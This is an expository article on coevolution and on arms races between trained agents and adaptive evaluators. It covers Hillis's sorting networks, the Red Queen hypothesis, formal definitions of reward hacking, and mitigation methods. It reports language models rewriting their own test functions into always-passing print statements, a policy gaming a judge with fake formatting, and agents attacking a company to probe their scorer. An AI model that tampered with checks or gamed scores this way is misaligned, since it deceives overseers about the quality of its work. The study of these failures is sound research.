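# Arms races between trained agents and the evaluators that adapt to them

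## Candidates, evaluators and the score between them

In an arms race between a trained agent and its evaluator, each side changes in response to the other. Training pushes the agent towards whatever earns a high score. The designer, or a second training process, then changes the evaluator, and the agent adapts again. Researchers in evolutionary computing have built this loop on purpose since about 1990, mostly because an agent that trains for long against one fixed test tends to learn how to pass that test rather than the skill it is meant to measure. The same loop now occurs in language model training, where the evaluator is often another neural network.

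A candidate is an agent, program or policy that some process selects or trains according to a numerical score. The evaluator is whatever produces that score: a test set, an opponent in a game, a reward model (a network trained to predict which outputs people prefer), a judge model that grades answers, or a monitor that looks for misbehaviour. Evolutionary researchers call the score fitness, and reinforcement learning researchers call it reward.

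### One rule for selection and reinforcement

Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates. It scores them, discards the low scorers and fills the gaps with mutated and recombined copies of the rest. Reinforcement learning usually keeps a single candidate, a policy, which assigns a probability to each action available in a situation, and it shifts those probabilities after seeing the rewards. On the surface the two have little in common, but to a first approximation both follow one rule, that what scores above average becomes more common:

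Δx = x(f − f̄)

In the evolutionary reading, x is one candidate type's share of the population, f is that type's score, f̄ is the population's average score, and Δx is the change in x after one round of selection.

Suppose a population has two types. Type A makes up 0.2 of it and scores 0.9, and type B makes up 0.8 and scores 0.5. The average score is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58. Type A's share therefore changes by 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.58) = 0.064, rising to 0.264. Type B's share changes by 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.58) = −0.064, falling to 0.736. The two changes cancel, so the shares still add up to one.

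The average score has risen from 0.58 to 0.6056. That gain of 0.0256 is exactly the variance of the scores in the starting population, and the same holds for any number of types as long as each type's score stays fixed. A variance is never negative, so under a fixed evaluator this rule can never lower the average score. If every candidate gets the same score, the variance is zero and selection stops, even if the candidates differ greatly in ways the score does not measure.

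In reinforcement learning, x is the probability that the policy gives to an action, f is the reward for that action, and f̄ is the policy's average reward. A policy typically computes a number called a logit for each action, then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. If an update adds η(f − f̄) to each logit, where η is a small step size, then each probability changes by very nearly ηx(f − f̄), which is the selection rule multiplied by η.

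Real algorithms follow the rule only roughly. Many evolutionary programs keep the top half of the population, so survival depends on scoring above the median rather than on the margin above the mean. Reinforcement learning has to estimate f and f̄ from samples. The rule also leaves out where new types come from, since selection only redistributes shares among existing types. New types come from mutation, recombination and random exploration.

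True quality is how well a candidate does what the designer wants, whether or not anyone measures it. The rule does not include it, so selection acts on f alone. The average score can therefore rise for a long time while true quality stays the same or falls. A rise in score without a matching rise in true quality is score inflation. Much of the worry about trained agents concerns one source of score inflation, specification gaming, which is behaviour that earns a high score by satisfying the evaluator while missing the designer's aim.

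### Evaluators that change

So far f has been a constant for each type. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues, 2020), a paper on simulating the contest between network attackers and defenders, distinguishes two ways to determine it. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm applies a fitness function that somebody wrote beforehand. A coevolutionary algorithm derives a candidate's fitness from its encounters with other evolving individuals. In the competitive version, one population consists of solutions and the other of tests. A solution gains fitness by passing the tests it meets, and a test gains fitness by showing that a solution is wrong.

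This arrangement suits tasks for which nobody has an independent measure of performance, such as games and much of software engineering. However, any ranking of candidates that faced different opponents is a noisy estimate, and a candidate's score can change later merely because it faces new ones. Having every candidate face every opponent reduces this noise, but with N individuals on each side it takes on the order of N² encounters, compared with N if each individual has a single encounter. The designer also has to decide how to combine the outcomes. A candidate that beats nine opponents and loses badly to a tenth scores well if the outcomes are averaged but poorly if only the minimum counts, and O'Reilly and colleagues list both methods among the options in use.

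### Hillis's sorting networks

The founding example is *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (1990), a short paper by W. Daniel Hillis, then at the parallel-computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation. Casas (2015), in *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing*, credits Hillis with the first use of coevolution in evolutionary computing. His task was to find small sorting networks.

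A sorting network is a sorting procedure whose steps do not depend on the data. Each step compares the items in two fixed positions and swaps them if they are out of order. Comparing positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again sorts any three items. Fewer comparisons make programs faster and circuits simpler, so people look for the shortest list of comparisons that sorts every input.

A sorting network that correctly sorts every sequence of zeros and ones will correctly sort any sequence, so 2ⁿ tests are enough to verify a network with n inputs. A score based on only some of those tests can still differ from the network's true quality. Without its last comparison, for example, the three-item network no longer sorts correctly, but it fails only on the input 1, 1, 0 and passes the other seven tests. An evaluator that draws three of the eight tests at random will miss the fault five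 times in eight and give the broken network a perfect score.

Hillis worked on networks with 16 inputs. In 1962 Bose and Nelson published a method that needed 65 exchanges for that size and conjectured that nobody could do better. Batcher, and independently Floyd and Knuth, found a network with 63 in 1964. Shapiro found one with 62 in 1969, and later that year Green found one with 60, which was still the best known when Hillis wrote.

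Hillis searched among short lists of comparisons for those that sorted best. He chose not to start from working networks and shorten them, because almost any mutation of a working network breaks it. Each individual carried two versions of its genetic material, as animals do. Where the versions agreed at a site, the network got one exchange, and where they differed it got both, so a network could have anything from 60 exchanges, which would match Green's record, to 120. Hillis also started every individual with the same 32 exchanges that open most of the best known networks.

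The score was the percentage of input cases that a network sorted correctly, which a random sample of cases could approximate. It did not include the network's length, although the goal was to find short networks. Hillis attributes the shortness of the successful networks to the genetics. A network that relied on both exchanges at a double site tended to have descendants that lacked one of them.

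Hillis ran populations of 65,536 individuals for up to 5,000 generations. In each generation, the better half of the population contributed to the next. Individuals lived on a grid that wrapped round at the edges, and they mated with near neighbours. Typically one good solution, or a few equally good ones, appeared early and spread. When there were several, each took over its own territory, and crosses between neighbouring territories failed to produce working networks. Progress usually ended there. The best network from these runs had 65 exchanges, no better than the method of 1962.

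Hillis attributed the failure to two causes. First, the networks got stuck in local optima, where every route from a reasonable solution to a better one led through something worse. Second, after the first few generations almost every viable network passed most of the evaluator's tests, so the tests gave hardly any information about which networks were better. In the selection rule, f − f̄ had shrunk to nearly zero. Picking harder tests in advance would not have solved this, because the tests that could separate better networks from worse ones depended on which networks had evolved, and that varied across the grid.

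He tried three remedies: changing the tests over time, changing them from place to place, and letting them evolve. He describes only the last in detail. A second population, the parasites, occupied the same grid as the networks, which he called hosts. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test cases. Each network was scored on the tests at its own grid position, and each parasite on how many of its tests that network failed. The parasites evolved by the same cycle of selection, mutation and recombination as the hosts.

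When the tests adapt, the networks' average score can fall even if the networks stay the same. Suppose that 0.8 of the networks have flaw A and 0.2 have flaw B, and that half of the tests expose A and half expose B. Both kinds of network then score 0.5. A test for flaw A succeeds against 0.8 of the networks and a test for flaw B against only 0.2, so applying the selection rule to the tests raises the share of A-tests by 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.15, to 0.65. Networks with flaw A now score 0.35 and those with flaw B score 0.65, which lowers the average from 0.5 to 0.41. This could not happen under a fixed evaluator. In the next round, the share of networks with flaw A falls.

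Hillis saw this as the main benefit. When a large population shares an imperfect solution, tests that expose its flaws spread, so no single flawed solution can dominate the grid for long. He describes waves of epidemic and immunity that kept the population changing. Runs with a fixed criterion tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, while runs with evolving tests did not, even after tens of thousands. The second benefit was that each network needed only a handful of tests, because tests that find faults become common. However, flaw B gains in the calculation because it is rare, and it could be the worse flaw.

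| Network with 16 inputs | Exchanges |
|---|---|
| Bose and Nelson, 1962 | 65 |
| Batcher; Floyd and Knuth, 1964 | 63 |
| Shapiro, 1969 | 62 |
| Green, 1969 (best known in 1990) | 60 |
| Simulated evolution without evolving tests | 65 |
| Simulated evolution with evolving tests | 61 |

The best network from the runs with parasites had 61 exchanges, four fewer than without them and one more than Green's.

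This evidence is weaker than the paper's reputation might suggest. Hillis gives the best length under each condition but not the number of runs or any measure of spread, and he gives no further figures to support his statement that evolving tests produced consistently better and faster results. Casas criticises the paper for this and finds its observations intuitive and loose. The longest runs with parasites also lasted many more generations than the 5,000 that Hillis gives as the limit for runs without them, although extra time would probably have helped the runs without parasites little if they stalled after a few hundred generations. A bigger problem is that there are no results for the two simpler remedies, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from tests that evolved against the networks and how much from tests that merely kept changing.

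Still, unlike many later experiments, this one lets anyone check whether the contest improved true quality without relying on either population. They can count the exchanges in a network and run all 65,536 tests on it.

### Arms races and how they end

Hillis wrote about hosts and parasites, and predators and prey, but not about arms races, which biologists had already defined. In 1979, Dawkins and Krebs observed in *Arms races between and within species* that an adaptation in one lineage can change the selection pressure on another and so produce a counter-adaptation. If this happens in both directions, it may lead to runaway escalation, which they called an arms race.

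Dawkins and Krebs sorted arms races in two ways, by whether the contestants belong to one species or two, and by whether the race is symmetric. Males that compete with other males are in a symmetric race, since each side wants more of the same thing. Cuckoos and the birds that raise their young are in an asymmetric race, since one side deceives and the other detects. The race between a candidate and its evaluator is also asymmetric. Two copies of a program that learn chess by playing each other are closer to a symmetric race.

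Dawkins and Krebs also argue that a lineage under strong selection may out-evolve one under weak selection. They call this the life-dinner principle, because the prey runs for its life and the predator only for its dinner. For trained agents and evaluators, the advantage would depend on how strongly and how often each side adapts. If a designer retrains the agent at every step but revises the grader once a month, the agent has many chances to find a weakness before the designer can fix it.

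They list four ways a race can end. Each has a counterpart in the contest between candidates and evaluators, though some are closer than others.

- One lineage may drive the other to extinction. Search algorithms usually hold the size of each population constant, as Hillis did, so the losers stay in place. What can happen is disengagement, in which one side is so far ahead that every opponent gets the same score and selection has nothing to work on.
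- One side may reach its optimum and thereby keep the other from reaching its own. A network that sorts every input has done this, because every parasite scores zero against it from then on. The scores are as flat as in disengagement, but here the flatness is what the designer was hoping for.
- Both sides may reach a local optimum together, as flowers and bees seem to have done. Neither gains from a small change. A local optimum need not be a good one, however, and two populations can settle far below what either could achieve.
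- The race may have no stable end and cycle continuously. In the calculation above, the tests turn on flaw A until flaw B is the common one, and then they have reason to turn on flaw B.

### The Red Queen

Writers on coevolution often mention arms races together with the Red Queen hypothesis, which the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed in 1973. The name comes from *Through the Looking-Glass*, where the Red Queen tells Alice that in her country it takes all the running one can do to stay in the same place. Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution* recounts that Van Valen used the geological lifespans of 25,000 taxonomic groups to argue that extinction rates had stayed constant over very long intervals. He explained this by proposing that the living environment of a species keeps getting worse because its competitors, predators and parasites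 keep evolving. OxfordStrat's *Leigh Van Valen* quotes him as writing that "each species is part of a zero-sum game against other species."

In *Running with the Red Queen*, Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014) summarise the Red Queen hypothesis as continual evolution with no change in average relative fitness, so it does not predict improvement. They add that Van Valen's law of constant extinction has proved controversial and that other researchers have questioned the fossil evidence for it. They also say that the broader idea that conflict between species drives evolution has been very influential.

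Their review also shows how the two ideas overlap by describing three kinds of Red Queen dynamics. In the fluctuating kind, parasites track whichever host type is common, rare types gain, and frequencies rise and fall without lasting improvement on either side. Hillis's epidemics sound much like this. In the chase kind, the victim evolves away from the exploiter through a space of many traits and the exploiter follows. In the escalatory kind, each side gains by exceeding the other on a single scale, such as toxin against resistance to toxin. Only this kind is an arms race in the sense of Dawkins and Krebs. Such a race can also stop, at a stable equilibrium or with an extinction, and the Red Queen dynamics then end too.

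The same two species can switch from one kind of arms race to another. Brockhurst and colleagues describe experiments with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a virus that infects it. In nutrient-rich liquid, the bacteria's resistance and the virus's infectivity both increased for a long period. After that, types continually replaced one another but neither trait increased further, apparently because more resistance would have reduced the bacteria's fitness too much. In soil, where nutrients are scarce and resistance reduces fitness more, this fluctuating pattern was present from the start. The kind of race depended as much on how far the next adaptation would reduce fitness as on which species were competing.

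Constant relative fitness doesn't show whether both sides are getting much better or neither is improving, which is a problem for anyone who watches only the scores. O'Reilly and colleagues give an example from outside biology, denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server until it can no longer serve its users. In records of these attacks, their number barely changes over time, although attackers and defenders keep replacing their methods. Some writers on evolutionary computing add to the confusion by using "Red Queen effect" to mean disengagement, as Casas does in one place, even though disengagement is a state in which the arms race has stopped.

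Hillis's contest produced better networks, but the selection rule does not guarantee that another contest will do the same. A designer who lets the evaluator adapt therefore has to ask when the race will cycle, when it will settle, and at what level of true quality it will settle. The designer also has to ask whether an adapting evaluator will remove specification gaming, hold it at some level, or move it to wherever the evaluator is still weak.

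## How a score comes apart from quality when the evaluator is fixed

How much an adapting evaluator can help depends on what went wrong under the fixed one and whether the designer could have corrected the problem without changing the evaluator.

### What counts as specification gaming

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI laboratory DeepMind, describes a robot arm that was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The score was the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block. The arm flipped the red block over to raise its bottom face, instead of stacking it on the blue one.

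A stricter definition than the one given so far helps to separate gaming from things that resemble it. A behaviour is specification gaming if it meets three conditions:

- The evaluator gives it a high score while working as the designer built it.
- It misses the designer's aim.
- It is there because it scores well, either because training made it more common for that reason or because the agent chose it with the score in view.

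A score can diverge from quality without any intent to game the evaluator. Sorting networks have no aims, yet selection on a fixed set of tests can fill a population with networks that pass those tests but fail to sort some other inputs.

Honest error fails the first condition. A network that leaves some inputs unsorted and loses points for it is merely a bad network.

A false positive counts as gaming only if training made it more common because it scored well. Take a three-item sorting network that lacks its last comparison and fails only on the input 1, 1, 0. If the evaluator always uses the same three tests and none of them is that input, the broken network gets a perfect score. When mutation first produces such a network, the high score is an accident. But if most of the population scores lower, selection copies the broken network as fast as it would copy a correct one, and after some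 generations the fault is common because of the score. The same output can therefore be an accident early in training and gaming later. To tell which it is, a researcher has to check whether training made it more frequent.

Tampering also fails the first condition, because the agent changes the scorer instead of satisfying it. For example, in *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems and let them rewrite the function that tested their code. Code that compiled earned a reward of 0.5, and code that passed every test earned another 3. Both models tried to rewrite the tests from the first training steps but mostly failed, because their own solutions could not pass the new tests. They went back to solving the problems for about fifteen steps, then resumed rewriting and replaced the tests with print statements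 that always succeed.

Whether and when the models went back to tampering depended on how scarce honest reward was. Phi-4-mini kept solving easier problems honestly, although Llama still went back to tampering on them. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count in each update, both models went back to tampering sooner. The selection rule may explain this, because an exploit's score exceeds the average by the most when honest attempts earn little.

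Krakovna and colleagues treat tampering and gaming as part of the same problem. A reply under DeepMind's *Specification gaming* distinguishes, within that problem, between failing to capture the task and failing to protect the implementation of a specification that does capture it. Separating tampering from gaming is useful in practice because they need different remedies. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting access to the test function would be simpler than the training method they propose. But restricting access would not have stopped the robot arm from flipping the block.

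Some cases are harder to classify than the Lego block. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, astonished human experts with a move against Lee Sedol, but this was not gaming, because the move helped to win the game, which was the aim. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an agent went in circles hitting the same green blocks instead of finishing the course. The designers had attached points to those blocks to guide the boat along the track, so the agent was gaming the points meant to guide it. A simulated robot that was supposed to walk exploited a bug in the simulator by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. The reward may have measured the right thing there, but this is gaming too, because the simulator helps to produce the score.

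The case of a simulated robot hand is harder to classify. The hand hovered between the camera and an object, so the people judging the video thought it had grasped the object. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts exploits by whether they act on the surface features of an answer, the judge or the surrounding environment, and it puts camera tricks in the same class as rewritten tests. On the stricter definition the hand was gaming, because it changed what the judges saw but not how they judged. The same trick could, however, count as interference with a sensor. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports that agents in a July evaluation attacked an outside company, apparently to learn how their own scorer worked. That attack was preparation for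 an exploit rather than an exploit in itself.

Whether an agent is gaming its score also depends on what the researchers want. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if researchers use Atari games only to compare learning algorithms, an agent that wins through a loophole has done what they wanted. The same play would be gaming if they wanted an agent that plays as the game's makers intended.

### When raising a score is always safe

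The examples show that a score can mislead, but not how often a score is free of the problem. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when raising an imperfect score could never lower true quality. They compare two reward functions, the true one and a proxy, over a set of policies that the training process might produce. Write J₁(π) for the return that policy π can expect under the first reward function and J₂(π) for its return under the second. The pair is hackable if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

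J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy is unhackable with respect to true quality if it never ranks a worse policy above a better one. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable proxy may give the same score to policies that differ in true quality.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot must clean each room fully or not at all, this proxy is unhackable. A policy with a higher proxy score is ahead by at least 1, and skipping the kitchen loses at most 1, so the policy is never worse for the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more to the owner.

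Now suppose the robot can act at random. One policy cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else, so it earns 0.6 on both the proxy and the true reward. Another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen, so it earns 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward. The worse policy now has the higher proxy score. This happens because randomness allows the proxy scores to differ by only 0.1, much less than the 1 that cleaning the kitchen adds to the true reward.

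Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens quite generally. If the set of policies contains an open set, meaning roughly that it has volume, then an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same score or rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, with the rewards as the weights. In a set with volume, those frequencies can shift a little in any achievable direction. Unless the proxy scores every policy the same or ranks them as the true reward does, some small shift raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

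The set of all policies that choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the current situation, has volume. So do the set of policies whose score is within any fixed margin of the best and the set of nearly deterministic policies. A designer therefore can't avoid this result by assuming that training will find only high-scoring policies. The result changes for a finite policy set. If at least two policies in the set behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that does not score every policy equally and whose ranking differs from the true one.

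That condition is easy to overlook. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reports the result as showing that an unhackable proxy must be a multiple of the true reward. This is true for sets of policies with volume but not for finite sets. It is less clear whether it is true for neural networks. A network with fewer parameters than there are situation-action pairs can represent only a set of policies with no volume, which the proof doesn't directly cover. Skalse and colleagues show that some infinite sets without volume have useful unhackable proxies and others do not.

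The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues admit. It counts a proxy as hackable if the proxy and the true reward rank any two policies in the set in opposite orders, even if training would never encounter that pair. For example, a reward for washing dishes is hackable because a robot could in principle solve climate change and earn nothing for it, but that is hardly a reason to worry about the reward. Optimising a hackable proxy also does not always lead to worse results. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising the proxy lowered true reward for five of nine hand-built proxies. The theorem rules out a general guarantee against hacking, but it does not establish how often training goes wrong.

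Laidlaw and colleagues offer a looser definition with that question in mind. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A reasonable proxy is one that correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy meets. In a traffic simulation, for instance, average speed goes with shorter journeys as long as people drive as they normally do. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the second half of the definition as a formula. With J for the true return, such a proxy is hackable if

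J(policy that maximises the proxy) < J(base policy)

This catches cases where optimisation leaves the designer worse off than before, but it misses a lot of gaming, because a candidate can waste most of its training on exploits and still end up better than it started.

### Wang and Huang's model

Skalse and colleagues ask whether a bad direction exists. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) try to work out where an optimised candidate ends up. They borrow from the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that employees with several tasks shift effort towards the ones their employer can measure. Wang and Huang state five axioms, none of which they think anyone working on alignment should be able to deny.

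1. Quality has at least two dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity. This is hard to dispute, but the number of dimensions depends on how the analyst divides quality up, as Wang and Huang concede. That does little harm to their first result, and more to their later one, which depends on counting dimensions.
2. The evaluator reports fewer dimensions than quality has. They apply this to every evaluator that outputs a single number, since one number gives the candidate only one direction in which to improve. But the designer's own objective in the model is also a single number, the weighted sum of all the dimensions. A score equal to that sum would distort nothing. Distortion comes from leaving dimensions out or weighting them wrongly, not from reporting one number.
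3. The candidate responds to the score. Without that, training would be pointless. The mathematics needs far more, though, namely that the candidate behaves as if it had found the best possible division of its effort. Hillis's networks often got stuck well short of the best solution, and reinforcement learning often does too.
4. Effort is finite, so more for one dimension means less for another. Some effort serves two dimensions at once, however. Careful reasoning can make an answer both more accurate and more coherent. Wang and Huang accept that such overlap weakens the effect, but argue that some neglect remains unless every unscored dimension moves exactly with the scored ones.
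5. Tools multiply the dimensions of quality. An agent with T tools faces at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 of them, because it can misuse each tool and also each combination of two tools that interact. The constant α is the fraction of pairs that do interact. With α = 1, ten tools give 55 dimensions and twenty give 210. The doubtful part is that α stays constant. An agent's fiftieth tool may interact with only three or four others, and then the number of dimensions grows roughly in line with T, not with its square.

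The first four axioms, plus the assumption about optimal effort, lead to a simple calculation. Let wᵢ be the weight that the designer puts on dimension i, rᵢ the weight that the evaluator puts on it, and λ a number between 0 and 1 for how far the score, as opposed to the designer's aims, drives the candidate. The candidate then acts as if its own weights were

λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a scored dimension
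(1 − λ)wᵢ for an unscored one

Suppose the designer gives two dimensions a weight of 1 each. The evaluator scores only the first, with a reward weight of 1, and λ is 0.5, so the candidate's weights are 1 for the first dimension and 0.5 for the second. The quality of each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the total effort is 1.

The designer would want equal effort on both dimensions, but the candidate maximises √e₁ + 0.5√e₂. At the optimum, a little more effort brings the same gain on either dimension, so 1/(2√e₁) = 0.5/(2√e₂). This gives √e₁ = 2√e₂, so the candidate puts four times as much effort into the first dimension as into the second.

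| | Designer's optimum | Candidate's optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Effort on the scored dimension | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Effort on the unscored dimension | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Quality of the scored dimension | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Quality of the unscored dimension | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Total quality | 1.41 | 1.34 |

The score rises from 0.71 to 0.89 while total quality falls by about 5 percent. Wang and Huang prove more generally that if λ is above zero and the evaluator leaves out at least one dimension, the candidate never puts more effort into an unscored dimension than the designer would, and total quality is lower than it could have been.

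Wang and Huang call this outcome an equilibrium, but the evaluator in their model has constant weights and no objective of its own. The 0.8 and 0.2 split is the candidate's best response to those constants. In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone, and a designer who saw this split would gain by scoring the second dimension as well. With equal reward weights on both dimensions, the candidate returns to 0.5 and 0.5. The model therefore covers only the first move of an arms race, whose outcome depends on how the evaluator responds. They list a version with several periods as future work.

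In the model, the candidate neglects unscored dimensions, but every point it earns reflects real quality on the scored dimension. The model therefore doesn't cover faked quality such as the robot arm's trick, since flipping a block isn't a way of doing half of the stacking task well.

Wang and Huang derive a distortion index, which is the candidate's weight on a dimension divided by the designer's. In the example it is 1 for the first dimension and 0.5 for the second. They suggest that developers could calculate it before releasing a system, since developers can measure how strongly a reward model responds to each feature of an answer. If a reward model puts too much weight on pleasing the user and too little on accuracy, the index indicates flattery.

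The index is sound as a ranking of equally weighted dimensions, but they are wrong to claim that a scored dimension with an index below 1 gets less effort than the designer would want. If the reward weight in the example falls from 1 to 0.5, the index of the first dimension becomes 0.75, but the candidate still spends 0.69 of its effort there, well above the 0.5 the designer would want. The effort a dimension gets depends on how its index compares with those of the other dimensions, and the second dimension's index is still 0.5.

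Their result on tools has a more serious problem. They correctly show from the fifth axiom that if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of dimensions that the evaluator covers falls towards zero. They then conclude that gaming gets worse without limit, assuming that distortion always grows as coverage falls. They never prove this assumption, and it is false in the worked example. With the same settings but 100 equally weighted dimensions, only one of which is scored, the candidate spends 0.039 of its effort on that dimension instead of 0.01. Total quality is then 0.5 percent below the best possible, compared with 5 percent when one dimension in two is scored.

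This odd result arises because the model assumes that any part of the candidate's behaviour not driven by the score follows the designer's weights perfectly. A candidate with no evaluator would therefore divide its effort exactly as the designer wished. Agents with more tools may well game more in practice, but the axioms don't establish this. Wang and Huang propose to test it by giving the same AI model larger and larger sets of tools and measuring the quality that the evaluator doesn't score.

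Finally, they conjecture that a candidate only shifts effort towards what the evaluator scores until it reaches some level of capability, after which it also spends effort on making its output harder to evaluate. Extra capability could then leave the designer worse off. The argument also assumes that evaluators never cover more dimensions as candidates grow more capable, and part of the proof is missing. Wu and Tang's models had only 3 to 4 billion parameters and attacked their tests from the start, but they did so by editing the evaluator's code, which the conjecture leaves out, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the conjecture is true.

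### Restraining the candidate instead

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the candidate did learn to fake quality. The candidates were small Qwen 2.5 language models trained on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. The evaluator was another Qwen 2.5 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and it stayed fixed during training. It was given the problem, the correct answer and the candidate's response, and it scored the response for correctness from 1 to 5.

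With no restraint on the half-billion-parameter candidate, its score from the judge soon rose sharply. Its accuracy on test problems, which the researchers measured with rule-based checks, peaked early and then fell. The candidate had started adding unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags, and the judge gave these answers high scores even though it was given the correct answer. This meets all three conditions for gaming, since the judge worked as built, the answers were wrong, and the brackets became more common because they scored well.

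Ackermann and colleagues kept the judge fixed and changed how the candidate is trained. The usual restraint is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, which subtracts from the score in proportion to how far the candidate's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Their alternative, gradient regularisation, subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steeply the average score changes as training adjusts the candidate's parameters. Training then favours regions where small changes to the parameters barely affect the score, without tying the candidate to the starting model.

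Regions where the score is flat should be safer, because a candidate at the top of a narrow spike is probably relying on a scoring error. If two almost identical answers get very different scores, and their true quality doesn't differ as sharply, at least one of the scores is wrong. The gradient grew just as accuracy began to collapse, which fits this account.

| Training | Accuracy, 0.5 billion parameters | Accuracy, 1.5 billion parameters |
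|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Judge, no restraint | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge, KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge, gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Rule, no restraint | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| Rule, KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Rule, gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% |

The figures for the smaller model are averages over three runs, while those for the larger one appear to come from single runs, but the gaps between the judge conditions are large. Gradient regularisation roughly doubled the smaller model's accuracy compared with no restraint and prevented the larger model's near-total collapse. Whether a result counts as hacking depends on the definition. By the standard of Laidlaw and colleagues, with the untrained model as the base policy, the larger model's fall from 37.5 to 1.9 percent counts. The smaller model's result does not, because its accuracy rose from 3.0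 to 20.7 percent, even though it could have reached about twice that without gaming.

The lower rows of the table show results for models trained with a rule instead of a judge. The rule compared the final answer with the correct one, and there was a separate reward for correct formatting. Models trained on the rule with no restraint beat models trained on the judge with the best restraint, by 11 percentage points for the smaller model and 5 for the larger. Replacing a weak judge with an exact check, where possible, seems to help more than restraining the candidate. The comparison is of little use for tasks that have no exact check, which are the tasks for which people need judges.

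Restraining the candidate can also lower its accuracy. When the evaluator was the rule, the KL penalty reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 52.1 to 44.2 percent, presumably because it held the candidate back from real improvements. Gradient regularisation raised accuracy even with this evaluator. Without it, the candidate concentrated on the formatting reward, which was easier to obtain, at the expense of correct answers. This is close to the neglect that Wang and Huang describe, except that here the evaluator scored both formatting and correctness.

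Ackermann and colleagues also count a drop in accuracy on hard questions as a form of "reward hacking", which they saw when they trained a model on competition mathematics with a rule as the evaluator. This example is less convincing. Wrong answers to hard questions also lower the score, so the drop looks more like a fault in learning.

Laidlaw and colleagues also penalise distance from a base policy, but they measure it differently. The usual KL penalty compares how the two policies choose actions. Even small differences in these choices can lead a policy into situations the base policy never meets, where the proxy is likely to fail. They therefore penalise differences in how often the policies reach each situation and take each action there. They prove that the proxy score minus a penalty of this kind gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and that the penalty needed is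 smaller when the proxy correlates more strongly with true reward. In simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control, and in language model training, their penalty gave higher true reward than the usual one. However, a designer who wanted to set the penalty's strength from the theory would need to know this correlation, and so would have to measure true quality on at least a sample of the base policy's behaviour.

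Wu and Tang use the candidate's internal activity instead. They found a direction in the model's activations that represents shortcuts, using pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they described taking an illegitimate shortcut. During training, they reduced the reward for attempts whose activations lay unusually far along that direction. They report that this suppressed test rewriting more reliably than removing the direction while the model generated its answers. The method is partly a restraint on the candidate, but the activation measure also becomes part of the evaluator because it contributes to the score, so a candidate could in principle learn to take shortcuts that the measure doesn't detect.

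The proof for gradient regularisation assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, but changing a single digit can make a correct arithmetic answer wrong. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that an evaluator may have optima that are flat and wrong. For instance, a judge that rewards every long answer would give similar answers similar but incorrect scores. Gradient regularisation could then push the candidate towards exploiting this flaw.

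## The game between a candidate and an adaptive evaluator

Unlike a fixed evaluator, an adaptive evaluator can lose the flaws it started with, but only if the process that updates it favours versions without them. The designer therefore has to choose a second score, the one used to train the evaluator, and that choice strongly affects how much specification gaming survives.

### Four aims for an evaluator

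Suppose five candidates do a task honestly and five use an exploit. The evaluator can choose among four tests, and the table gives its reward for each test under four aims. If it aims to catch candidates out, it earns a point for every candidate that fails. If it aims to predict true quality, it earns a point for every correct verdict. If it aims to tell candidates apart, it earns a point for every pair in which one passes and the other fails. If it aims to approve what candidates produce, it earns a point for every candidate that passes.

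| Test | Catching out | Predicting quality | Telling apart | Approving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails all ten | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fails the five exploiters | 5 | 10 | 25 | 5 |
| Fails the five honest candidates | 5 | 0 | 25 | 5 |
| Passes all ten | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

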